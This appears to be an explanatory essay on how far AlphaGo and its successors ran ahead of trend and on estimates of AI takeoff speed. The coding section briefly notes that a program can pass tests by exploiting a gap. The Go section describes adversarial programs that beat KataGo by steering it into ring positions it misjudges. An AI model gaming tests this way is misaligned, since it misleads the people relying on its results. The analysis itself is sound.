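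DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. This network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught program beat it within 24 hours. Some of the improvement over earlier versions came from the network's design rather than self-play. In a separate test on a fixed set of games, a newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added around 600 more.

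### Which version beat which opponent

DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero, and accounts often mix up their results. The first trained for three days and won 100 games to 0 against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. The second, with a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days and reached an Elo rating of 5,185. It won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program.

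| Date | Program | Opponent and score | Elo rating | Training | Hardware to play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | AlphaGo Fan | Fan Hui, 5–0 | 3,144 | Human games, then self-play; one week for the value network | 176 GPUs |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo Lee | Lee Sedol, 4–1 | 3,739 | Human games, then self-play; several months | 48 TPUs |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Leading professionals online, 60–0 | 4,858 | Human games, then self-play | 4 TPUs |
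| May 2017 | AlphaGo Master | Ke Jie, 3–0 | 4,858 | As above | 4 TPUs |
| October 2017 (published) | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day | AlphaGo Lee, 100–0 | – | 3 days, 4.9 million games | 4 TPUs |
| October 2017 (published) | AlphaGo Zero, 40-day | AlphaGo Master, 89–11 | 5,185 | 40 days, 29 million games | 4 TPUs |
| December 2017 (preprint) | AlphaZero | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day, 60–40 | – | 34 hours, 21 million games | 4 TPUs |

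(TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks.)

AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee Sedol, so there was still some doubt about whether it was better than every human. Little doubt remained after Master won 60 games in a row and then beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Master was trained only on whether it won or lost, not on the margin, so its half-point win in the first game against Ke Jie, the smallest possible, doesn't mean the players were close in strength.

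The ratings agree well with the result of the match between the two strongest programs. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above Master, which predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and it won 89. The 100–0 result gives only a rough lower limit on the rating gap, because a player about 600 points ahead would have a 5 percent chance of winning all 100 games, and a player much further ahead would get the same score.

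It is harder to tell how far above humans these programs were. Silver and colleagues warn that ratings based on self-play are unrealistically high, so they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players. But AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 comes from games against other programs, so it is a better measure of its lead over them than of its lead over people.

### AlphaZero

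*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which applied almost the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected each position to get eight training examples from one. AlphaZero didn't, because this doesn't work in chess, where pawns move in only one direction. It also skipped the 400-game test and always used its latest network. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the one that learned Go couldn't play chess.

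The 60–40 win over the three-day AlphaGo Zero corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points. DeepMind didn't report a match against the 40-day version, so AlphaZero may not have been its strongest Go program. In the preprint, AlphaZero overtakes AlphaGo Lee after eight hours and finishes training in 34. The final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, published a year later, reports that AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 30 hours, finished training in 13 days, and won 61 percent of its games against AlphaGo Zero. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training, and later won 155 games and lost 6 in a match of 1,000, with the rest drawn.

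### Hardware for playing and for training

The World Economic Forum reported that AlphaGo Zero beat the original AlphaGo "using less computing power". This is true of the match, in which AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with 4 TPUs and the original AlphaGo used 48 TPUs spread over many machines. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) attributes the drop in computing power needed to play to better hardware and, more recently, better algorithms. But training AlphaGo Zero took far more than 4 TPUs.

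Adjusting AlphaGo Zero's network took 64 GPUs and 19 servers. The paper doesn't report how much hardware generated the self-play games, but it must have been a lot. If a typical game lasted 200 moves, 4.9 million games at 0.4 seconds a move would add up to about 12 years of play. To finish them in three days, DeepMind would have needed to run around 1,500 games at once.

DeepMind did publish the number of chips it used to train AlphaZero. It used 5,000 TPUs to generate the games and a separate set of newer TPUs to train the networks, numbering 64 according to the preprint or 16 according to the final paper. AlphaZero trained in hours partly because it used more than a thousand times as many chips for training as for playing a match.

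## How far ahead of trend the Go programs were, and what that shows

Whether DeepMind's Go programs marked a jump depends on how fast earlier programs had been improving. Christiano tried to estimate that rate in 2021, while arguing about AI forecasting in an online chat with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who works on AI timelines.

### Christiano's estimate

Christiano thought Go programs had been gaining about 200 Elo points a year. DeepMind's ratings put its strongest program about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. (He calls it AlphaZero, but he took the ratings from the AlphaGo Zero paper.)

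3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress

16 − 5 years actually taken = 11 years early

He then made two corrections. At least two of the years came from running the program on more powerful hardware during games, and ratings based on self-play exaggerate the gaps between the strongest programs. This left 7 to 9 years. In a later edit he raised his best guess to about 10, adding that he had understated how much of the gain came in reaching Lee Sedol's level.

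AI Impacts calls a result 10 to 100 years ahead of trend a moderate discontinuity. Christiano's best guess is at the bottom of that range, and his 7 to 9 years would fall below it.

At 200 Elo points a year, a ten-year lead is 2,000 points. By the Elo formula, a 2017 program on the old trend would have won about one game in 100,000 against the one DeepMind built.

### The choice of measure

Christiano had first measured playing strength in handicap stones, the extra stones that a weaker Go player may place on the board before the game starts. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. He estimated that DeepMind's best program was 7 to 10 stones ahead of that trend, subtracted about three to account for computing power, and concluded that it was five or six years early.

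Yudkowsky distrusted the unit of measurement and said that Elo was the obvious choice. He asked what the history of computer chess would look like measured in pawn handicaps. He worried that someone had searched the possible measures in hindsight until they found one that made AlphaGo seem predictable. Going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years felt like a huge leap to him. He also doubted that the programs of 2012 were as strong as their amateur ranks suggested, since they might have earned those ranks in unusually fast games.

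Christiano answered that by a "stone" he meant a fixed Elo difference of about 230 points, and that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, which answers the charge of hindsight. The unit also matters less than Yudkowsky feared, because 3,200 points is about 14 stones, which would make the program nine years early instead of 11, before any corrections. But Christiano's estimate rose from five years to ten within a few hours, on the same evidence, so neither figure is very solid.

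### One jump or four steps

The 11 years cover several programs, while AI Impacts counts the progress made on a single occasion. DeepMind's published ratings make it possible to split the total. The table assumes the 2012 program was rated 1,985, as Christiano's gap implies, and dates it to October 2012.

| Program | Date | Elo rating | Years of progress at the old rate | Years taken | Years early |
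|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best program of 2012 | October 2012 | 1,985 | – | – | – |
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | 5.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | December 2016 | 4,858 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day | October 2017 | 5,185 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

No single step was worth close to ten years of progress at the trend rate. The step to Master was the largest, and the step to AlphaGo Zero was worth less than a year. AlphaGo Zero was remarkable much more for how it learned than for how far it raised the record.

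If DeepMind had released no results between the Fan Hui match and the AlphaGo Zero paper, the same progress would have looked like a single jump, equal to about eight years of progress at the earlier rate. So the size of a discontinuity depends partly on how often a company releases results. Either way, programs improved several times faster than before for about two years, which would have mattered more than the number of jumps to anyone who had to respond.

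The rise also looks less abrupt over a longer period. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that programs passed human beginners by 1987 at the latest and the best humans in 2017, so they took more than 30 years to cross the human range.

### What people had forecast

Wei, in *Notch one more for computers*, recalls people saying after Deep Blue's victory at chess that humans would stay ahead at Go for a long time. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, go*, reported that Crazy Stone, given a four-stone head start, had beaten a top professional, which made it about as good as a very strong amateur. Programs had improved dramatically after researchers began using Monte Carlo methods around 2005, but progress had since slowed. The three still expected programs to match the best humans "eventually".

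Experts disagreed about how soon programs would master Go. After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, people often said that experts had expected this to take another ten years. Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published the day before the Lee Sedol match, names one such expert, Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. But when Brundage asked Michael Bowling in early 2015 how long superhuman Go would take, Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, said five years at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years, which was off by a year.

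There were also signs in the research. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained a neural network in 2014 that beat GNU Go, a traditional program, in 86 percent of games without searching ahead. A year later Facebook had a program combining a neural network with search, and MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine* suggested that humans might be about to lose their lead.

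Yamashita's near miss is consistent with a program ten years ahead of trend, because the two figures measure different things. Yamashita predicted when programs would pass the best human, while Christiano measured how far they had got by 2017. Christiano said DeepMind was only slightly ahead of schedule in beating the best humans but did it with a huge margin to spare. Brundage puts Lee Sedol's rating at about 3,500. At 200 points a year from 2012, programs would have reached that rating in 2020, four years after the match. Yamashita's earlier date probably reflects the burst of progress just before 2011, and Brundage thinks the later slowdown would have made him push it back.

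Even after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Jonathan Schaeffer, who had co-written the 2014 article, and the Go programmer David Fotland both told Scientific American, wrongly, that Lee Sedol would beat it. Brundage instead extended DeepMind's graph of playing strength against hardware and gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. Simple extrapolation did better than intuition in both cases, though two cases aren't many. Brundage also knew of no careful survey of expert opinion about Go, so the claim that "experts expected ten more years" may rest on little more than Coulom's prediction.

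### More people and more chips

DeepMind put far more people and hardware into Go than anyone had before. Brundage says 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's program. The hardware gap was even wider. According to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, programs at one event in November 2014 ran on two-core laptops, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs against Fan Hui eleven months later.

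Brundage tries to separate the effect of hardware from the effect of new ideas. The smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested, with 48 processors and one GPU, was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, another leading program, and perhaps no better than the newest version of Zen. It was rated about 2,200, while the same design with more hardware was rated well over 3,000. At the old rate of progress, those 800 points would have taken four years, so Christiano's allowance of at least two years for hardware looks reasonable and may be too small for the early versions. Hardware explains less of the strength of Master and AlphaGo Zero, which played on only four chips, though training them took many more.

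Go programs still jumped ahead of trend, even though the extra effort explains why. Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes an argument that AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology and yet broke the trend in Go. Its ingredients had improved gradually, but a plot of Go programs' strength would not have shown that improvement.

The question for takeoff is whether somebody could still increase the effort this suddenly. Christiano thinks not. He calls Go an "innovation", where a few people try something and can surprise everyone, and modern AI an "industry", which already attracts enormous sums and improves predictably. Yudkowsky accepts the distinction but expects AGI to arrive more like the first aeroplane than like next year's car. Spending in 2026 supports Christiano's view, since no company could outspend the rest of the field the way DeepMind outspent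 a few hobbyists and academics. But a company can still move a large budget to one problem quickly, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it shifted research compute to AI coding work. If a company did this for a neglected part of AI research, progress there might look a lot like Go.

### Architecture against accumulated knowledge

The Go programs also seemed to bear on the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky about how much architecture matters. Architecture here means the basic design of a mind or program, such as how it learns and searches, as opposed to what it knows. A team with a better design could pull ahead of everyone in weeks if architecture matters most, but if knowledge matters most, the team would still have to give its system facts and skills that many people take many years to gather.

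Much of the argument was about Cyc, a project in which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat tried to give a computer common sense by having people write down facts. In the 1980s Lenat had built Eurisko, a program that could modify its own rules of thumb, and Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI. Lenat concluded from Eurisko that architecture is overrated and that AI learned slowly because it knew so little. Hanson found this reasonable and added that if Lenat was right, a sudden takeoff based on a new architecture was less plausible.

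Yudkowsky thought that Cyc knew almost nothing. He proposed a test in which someone replaces every English word inside a program with a random code and checks what the program can still do. Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, whereas Cyc could do little except some simple mathematics. Hanson objected that the same treatment would destroy a person's ability to hold a conversation. Yudkowsky then argued that telling things to a mind is useless unless it has the right machinery. A chimpanzee's brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc, he said, yet nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France.

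In a later post, Hanson compared minds to cities. The land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because of how a vast number of details fitted together, and nobody expects a brilliant new theory of cities to let one town suddenly outdo all the others. He thought minds also had so many interdependent parts that they improve best a little at a time. As Yudkowsky remembers it, Hanson attributed the human lead over chimpanzees to a one-time gain from being able to accumulate knowledge at all.

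### What Yudkowsky inferred from AlphaGo Zero

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted the program as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. Over centuries, Go players had developed standard openings, tactics and ways of teaching them to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of this and played better than the versions that had learned from human games. Yudkowsky understood Hanson to believe that this kind of accumulated knowledge would prevent rapid gains.

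This is a strong point about Go, but a player can rediscover the openings from the rules alone, given enough games. Nobody can learn the side effects of a new drug through self-play. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and replied that humans had the same rules and still needed centuries. He said that people who now want to rely on the real world being slow to learn about should write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it.

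Yudkowsky also pointed to how simple the program was and who had built it. Hanson expected AI for any particular field to need many components from many companies, which would keep any one laboratory from getting far ahead. But AlphaGo Zero needed one neural network and a search algorithm. Yudkowsky thought that if nobody else could build it, the reason was either Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise.

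DeepMind had a real lead. In *it's alphago*, a January 2017 mailing-list discussion among Go programmers, one programmer judged that rivals could possibly match AlphaGo's first published version within a year, but that matching the version that played Lee Sedol would be very hard and matching anything later would be nearly impossible. One reason he gave was that DeepMind hadn't published its improvements. The lead didn't last. The writer Henrik Karlsson puts the release of Leela Zero, a free open-source program, about 18 months after AlphaGo. By then DeepMind had published its method, so rivals didn't have to invent it. An 18-month lead is short for an industry but would be very long in a takeoff that lasted weeks.

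The speed impressed Yudkowsky as well. In about two years, Go programs went from losing to professionals to being far stronger than them, without any program redesigning itself. Most of his case for FOOM had rested on self-improvement, and this looked like FOOM without it. But the two years cover only the top of the human range, and DeepMind's engineers spent them redesigning the program.

Yudkowsky hadn't predicted any of this. He admits he bet against AlphaGo's progress and lost money, and concludes that "reality held a more extreme position than I did on the Yudkowsky-Hanson spectrum". A result he didn't expect can still be evidence for his view over Hanson's, if Hanson's view made it even less likely. But a theory deserves less credit for a result its author bet against. Christiano also complained in 2021 that Yudkowsky kept citing AlphaGo without predicting what would jump next.

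### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero provided very little evidence about the question they had been debating. He doubted that a single system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy, but he had never denied that an AI could improve quickly at one task.

Hanson pointed out that computer science already has many simple tools that are superhuman at something, such as sorting lists or fitting statistical models. He saw AlphaGo Zero as one more such tool, and having N + 1 of them instead of N is little evidence about whether a few simple tools will ever be enough. In his experience, software that does many things is a complicated combination of tools, and most of the work goes into managing the complexity.

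He also argued that one clever idea can transform a firm's product, but no single idea changes a nation's output much because that output combines so many products. He thought a Go program was like a firm's product and AGI would be more like a nation's output. To persuade him otherwise, someone would have to collect data on many software projects and show that AI advances were unusually large and general. He granted that neither side could easily prove the other wrong, and that the chance of a local FOOM wasn't zero.

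Hanson is right that one program is a small sample, and that Go is a narrow game. But AlphaZero soon learned chess and shogi with almost the same method, which is some evidence that generality may be easier to achieve than he thought. Language models have since provided some support for each man's view. They do a huge variety of tasks with one fairly simple kind of network, which is not what Hanson's picture of many specialised parts suggests. But they learned to do this from an enormous amount of human writing, so accumulated knowledge did matter, and several companies have models of similar strength.

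### Which features of Go other work shares

Christiano conceded in the 2021 discussion that if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero improved at Go, the improvement would be "extremely fast". The disagreement is about whether AI would improve AI that way. AlphaGo Zero could learn in days because Go has exact rules, a computer can play it millions of times, and every game has a clear winner. DeepMind could also get far ahead because few people had invested much in the problem. Other kinds of work in 2026 have some of these features.

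| Feature | Go | Formal mathematics | Coding | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | Yes | For the language, but seldom for what the user wants | No |
| Cheap practice | Thousands of games at once | Software checks each proof | Most tests run quickly | Only for small experiments |
| Clear result | Always | A proof is valid or it isn't | Only as good as the tests | For some narrow goals |
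| Little earlier investment | Yes | Until recently | No | No |

Mathematics comes closest when people write proofs in a formal language that software can check line by line. DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for such proofs using a method based on AlphaZero. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. However, it needed up to three days for some problems, while human contestants get nine hours for the whole set.

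AI companies now train language models in a somewhat similar way. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to produce reasoning like that behind the correct ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero, which learned to reason this way without worked examples from people. Its score on a difficult American math contest rose from about 16 percent to 71 percent. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves, R1-Zero started from a model already trained on a vast amount of human text.

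Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent of its own strength at every stage, so it won and lost often enough to learn from both. Checkable rewards don't do this for a language model, which needs someone to supply problems of the right difficulty. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, a set of 16 attempts will contain no success to learn from 98 percent of the time. Researchers are trying to get models to set their own problems, but the models then need some way to tell which problems are worth solving.

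A computer can check code against tests, but people or other programs have to write those tests. A program can pass them by exploiting a gap, and a bad test can reject code that works. It is also hard to tell from tests whether the code will be easy to change next year or whether anyone needed it. Coding is fairly similar to Go when the task is well specified and the tests are good, so rapid progress on such tasks should surprise nobody. A whole software project is less like Go.

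AI research is the case that matters most for takeoff, and it has the least in common with Go. Some parts have a clear score, such as making a training program run faster, and AI has improved quickly at those. But a company may have to train a large model for months to find out whether a new method works at full size, while AlphaGo Zero finished a game in minutes. There is also no rule for deciding whether a research question was the right one to ask. A fast loop like AlphaGo Zero's therefore seems plausible for the parts of AI research that a computer can check quickly, with the rest limited by the speed of experiments and human judgment. How much such a loop would speed up AI research overall depends on how much of the work AI developers can turn into checkable tasks.

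### Losing to unusual play

Even in Go, superhuman programs have turned out to be less reliable than they seemed. Some years after AlphaGo, researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest open-source Go programs. The new program won almost every game, although ordinary amateurs could beat it. It steered KataGo into strange positions that KataGo misjudged, typically ones where a large group of stones formed a ring, and human players learned to do the same. Researchers later tried several defences, including extra training on such positions and a different type of neural network, but new attacks still beat every version they tested.

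KataGo had learned mostly from games against itself, in which these positions rarely came up. Its rating accurately measured its strength against opponents who played more or less sensibly. Training on checkable rewards could leave similar gaps in a coding system, because a model practices only on the problems its developers think to include.

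## How long the step to superhuman AI would take

The best Go programs went from losing to professionals to easily beating all of them in about two years. For AI that can do every kind of intellectual work, writers on takeoff have considered timescales from minutes to centuries. Much of that range comes from using different start and end points.

### Where each clock starts and stops

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines takeoff as the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. As AI Impacts summarises his terms, a fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. These are labels rather than forecasts. A three-year takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale, but most people would now call it slow.

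Christiano measures takeoff speed by economic growth. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

Tom Davidson measures takeoff from an earlier point than Bostrom does. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. He chose this period because he thinks people disagree more about the approach to human level than about what follows.

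Two later estimates start from the point when AI can do all AI research. In 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how much progress better software alone could then bring within a year. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, estimate how long AI progress would take to reach ten times today's pace.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, starts counting slightly earlier, when AI can do all of an AI company's coding. It stops at superintelligence, which it defines as AI that is twice as far above the best humans as the best humans are above ordinary professionals.

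| Estimate | Start | End | Duration | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries | None, since these are definitions |
| Christiano (2018) | World output begins a four-year doubling | World output begins its first one-year doubling | At least four years if takeoff is slow, which he thinks about two-thirds likely | Weaker AI already speeds up growth a great deal |
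| Davidson (2023), first stage | AI could readily do 20% of cognitive work | AI could readily do 100% | About 3 years | More compute and better algorithms are enough to reach AGI |
| Davidson (2023), second stage | AGI | AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work | Under a year | AGI multiplies research effort on software more than tenfold |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI can do all AI research | One year later | 60% chance of more than 3 years' progress in that year, 20% chance of more than 10 | Gains come from software only |
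| AI Futures Project (2025) | AI can do all of an AI company's coding | Superintelligence | About a year in its first scenario; under a year to many years in its later model | AI's research judgment keeps improving |
| Chan and colleagues (2026) | AI can do all AI research | AI progress at ten times today's pace | About 17 months | No shortage of compute or data |

Only Davidson's second stage covers the same period as Bostrom's definition. Davidson's three years are almost over when that period begins. Chan and colleagues measure the time to reach a speed rather than a level of ability, so their 17 months could end before or after AI becomes superhuman at all intellectual work.

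These durations do not indicate when the step would begin. Davidson's 2023 model separately forecast when AGI would arrive, with a median year of 2043. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast arrival dates later, and in April 2026 it moved them earlier again.

### How Davidson got to three years

Davidson describes takeoff in terms of a distance to cover and the speed of covering it. He measures the distance in effective compute, the physical compute used to train a model multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. His best guess is that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training an AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive work. By "readily", he means that organisations could profitably use AI for the work and could make the necessary changes within a year if they tried.

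To estimate the speed, he first assumes that AI gives researchers no help. Effective compute in the largest training run then grows about threefold a year, so a 10,000-fold increase takes about eight years. A more careful model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, raises this to 12 years. When he assumes AI takes over a growing share of chip and software research, the estimate drops to five years.

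He then ran many simulations with different inputs. Leaving out combinations that made no sense, such as a huge gap before an AGI that was easy to train, lowered the median to about four years. Allowing that AI research might be easier to automate than other work lowered it to three.

The time required depends heavily on the size of the gap. Davidson considers anything from a tenfold to a 100-million-fold increase plausible, which would take 2 to 16 years at the speed in his simplest calculation.

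There is only indirect evidence about how much more compute AI would need to go from doing 20 percent of human cognitive work to doing all of it. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and an AI model three times as large, trained on three times as much data, needs roughly ten times the compute. If a chimpanzee could not do even 20 percent of human cognitive work, the gap might be only about tenfold. But machines have probably taken over most of the mental work that people did in 1700, when most of them farmed, without coming close to doing the rest. AI might likewise reach 20 percent through speed and memory while remaining far from 100.

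Davidson adjusted the results by eye to allow for sudden jumps and for delays in training and using AI. He arrived at a 10 percent chance that the first stage takes less than about four months, a 50 percent chance that it takes less than three years, and a 20 percent chance that it takes more than ten years. He described these probabilities as "massively in flux".

He has since changed both his question and when he expects it to matter. In 2023 he thought that AI could readily automate less than 1 percent of cognitive tasks. In a 2026 paper, he and his co-authors expect AI to do most AI research within a few years and take seriously the possibility of full automation in that time. His median estimate in 2023 was that automation of AI research and chip research together would take five years to rise from 20 percent to 100 percent. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its research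 in August 2026. If that marks the start of the five years, his estimate implies full automation in about 2031. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic's figure comes from one company, covers work under human supervision and leaves out chips.

Takeoff would also be faster in Davidson's model if AGI came earlier. If AGI needed 100,000 times less compute than he assumed, he would raise the chance of a first stage shorter than a year from about 25 percent to about 40 percent, because the gap would be smaller and companies could cross much of it by using a larger share of the world's chips. Their heavy spending since 2023 has already increased that share, which leaves less room to increase it further.

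### Seventeen months, step by step

Chan and colleagues base their calculation on the growth law in which λ is the return to extra research effort and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. They average estimates for three areas of AI research and get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, a difference of 0.39.

The first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent rate. Each doubling then speeds up progress by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next one takes about 76 percent as long. Progress becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine to simplify the sum:

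4.5 months × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The average speedup over the full 17 months would be smaller. The company would have made 8.5 doublings' worth of software progress, which would have taken 38 months at the old pace.

Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change to the inputs | Time until progress is ten times faster |
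|---|---|
| None | 17 months |
| First doubling takes 20% longer | 21 months |
| β is 20% higher | 33 months |
| λ is 20% lower | 55 months |
| λ is 30% lower | Never |

The estimate is most sensitive to λ, the return to extra research effort. It depends on a small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in either can change it a great deal. The value used for λ, 1.40, is also unusually high. It implies that a team twice as large makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Ord gives 1 as the usual maximum because larger teams duplicate work. Setting λ to 1 and lowering β to keep their ratio the same gives about 23 months, so the high value alone does not invalidate the estimate.

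Uncertainty about the ratio is more serious, because in two of the three areas the 90 percent intervals extend below 1, where progress would slow after full automation. Chan and colleagues explain that the historical data come from years when compute was growing rapidly, so some apparent returns to research may be returns to compute. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

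The calculation may also assume too slow a start. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write). On research tasks, AI models produced about half a million tokens per run, in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction. Even a small fraction of that workforce should shorten the first doubling to less than 4.5 months, unless the researchers have to wait for experiments.

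Davidson and Houlden include an initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and allow for a limit on how good software can get. Their explosion can therefore be fast and still end after a few years' worth of progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, once AI does all the coding, progress can keep accelerating if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Otherwise, the step to superintelligence can take many years.

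### What cannot be hurried

A company has to train a new model before using it, and the largest training runs can take three months or more. If software progress were ten times as fast as it is today, software quality would double about every two weeks. A company that released a model after each three-month run would have to make each one about 100 times as efficient as the last to maintain that pace. If the step to superhuman AI required six such models in a row, it would take at least 18 months, however quickly the AI could think.

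Companies can work around this limit by improving the same model after its main training or by finding more efficient methods that shorten the run, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report how long their training cycles take, which would give outsiders an early sign that the minimum training time was falling.

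Experiments take time too. AI could design smaller tests that predict whether a method will work at full size, but nobody knows how much time that would save.

A takeoff based on software avoids the long wait for better chips but is limited to existing ones. Ord lists several limits it could reach, including a lack of training data for some skills and the best performance neural networks can achieve on a given amount of hardware. Takeoff could therefore start quickly and then stall before AI was far beyond human level in everything.

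The effects of superhuman AI would also depend on work in the physical world. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, since even a superhuman AI might have to wait for scientific experiments, specialised materials and regulators. In their example, AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time.

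Davidson separates what AI can do from what people let it do. He expected about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive work and AI that could do all of it. But he thought AI under human control would take about ten years to go from actually doing 20 percent of economic tasks to doing more than 95 percent. He reasoned that new technology usually spreads slowly, workers would resist, and people would hesitate to hand over important decisions. He expected AI outside human control to have a much more sudden effect, because it would no longer need people's permission.

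### Measuring takeoff by economic output

World output grows about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, so neither of the doublings in Christiano's test has begun.

A takeoff that passed his test as slow could still feel very fast. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines that AI can replace human workers perfectly and that its output triples every year. Suppose that human output stays at 1 and AI begins at about 1 percent of it:

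| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.11 | 7% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 100% |

Total output almost doubles over the first four years, and even slight growth in human output would complete the doubling. Total output then doubles again in year five. This takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, even though the economy goes from normal-looking growth in year one to doubling annually four years later.

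Kokotajlo objects to using economic output to measure takeoff at all. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, and he thinks it could easily come before growth speeds up. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but it might be worth the price to a political faction or an army. Building factories and reorganising businesses around a new technology takes years, while a war or a political takeover can be over sooner.

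He gives the example of European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and the rest of the world could no longer easily reverse this. World economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850, so anyone using output to judge how much the world was changing would have missed most of the conquest.

Kokotajlo would instead call a takeoff slow if people had smaller failures to learn from before a catastrophe, if many were already alarmed, and if several projects had similar AI. These conditions are closer to what matters but harder to measure. Yudkowsky disagrees more fundamentally, because he expects growth to remain ordinary until AI kills everyone, in which case the economy might never double in four years or in one.

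Christiano's view that somewhat weaker AI would speed up economic growth before superhuman AI arrived is plausible if companies can adopt new AI quickly. It is much less plausible if its first important uses are secret or if regulation keeps it out of most jobs. Anyone can check published statistics for faster growth, but the statistics might come too late to help, so ordinary growth in 2026 is weak evidence that a takeoff is far away.

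### What experts expected by 2026

Many researchers took an intelligence explosion seriously before AI did much of their work. The Future of Life Institute's *are we close to an intelligence explosion* reports that 53 percent of respondents to a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50 percent likely. The survey described it as a feedback loop that would make technological progress more than ten times faster over less than five years, once AI had automated most research and development. The question covered progress in all technology, not only AI, and did not ask when that automation would arrive.

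In July 2025, CSET held an expert workshop on AI that does AI research. The workshop report describes a split between those who see the growing use of AI in research as a step towards rapid acceleration and those who see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. In interviews with 25 participants, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The companies' researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have more reason to believe in what they are building.

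Many of these people co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues that the research organisation GovAI posted on September 28, 2026. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They conclude that existing evidence is consistent with an explosion driven by software, and that such an explosion could compress years of progress into months or less, but they do not give a probability. Their agreement shows that many experts now take the possibility seriously, but the case for it still depends on the limited data behind the 17-month estimate.

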